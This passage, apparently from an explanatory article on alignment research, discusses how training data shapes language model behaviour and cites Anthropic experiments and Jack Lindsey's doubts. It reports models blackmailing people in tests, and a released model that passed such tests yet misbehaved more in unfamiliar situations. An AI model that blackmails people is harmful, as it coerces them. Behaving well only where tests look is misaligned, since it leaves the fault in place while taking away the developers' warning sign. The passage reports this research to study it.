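The examples in the second and third rows teach the same choices, but those in the second row removed only one third of the misbehaviour, while those in the third removed most of it. Many possible rules can fit the same examples of good conduct, just as "pick the red ones" and "pick the soft ones" both fitted the first season's tomatoes. Including the reasons in the examples seems to narrow down which rule the model learns.

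The result from the advice data is more encouraging because that data looks so unlike the tests. In its conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it. The model trained on this data also did best in a separate, broader audit. Training on close copies of the tests improved the test scores but not the audit results. This is risky because developers lose a warning sign while the fault remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

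In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, combined with stories, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In smaller models, the benefit of the documents survived further training on rewards. Training on such material is also a perturbation, and it resembles emergent misalignment in reverse because narrow data improves behaviour broadly. The theory of corrupted utility functions has no close counterpart to this effect, because correcting a few scores in a fixed utility function would not correct the others.

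Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful in December 2026, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both views can be true, since Kutasov and colleagues found that most of their first attempts also generalised badly, and their successes cover a limited set of tests. One of their results supports Lindsey's view. After training on the documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.
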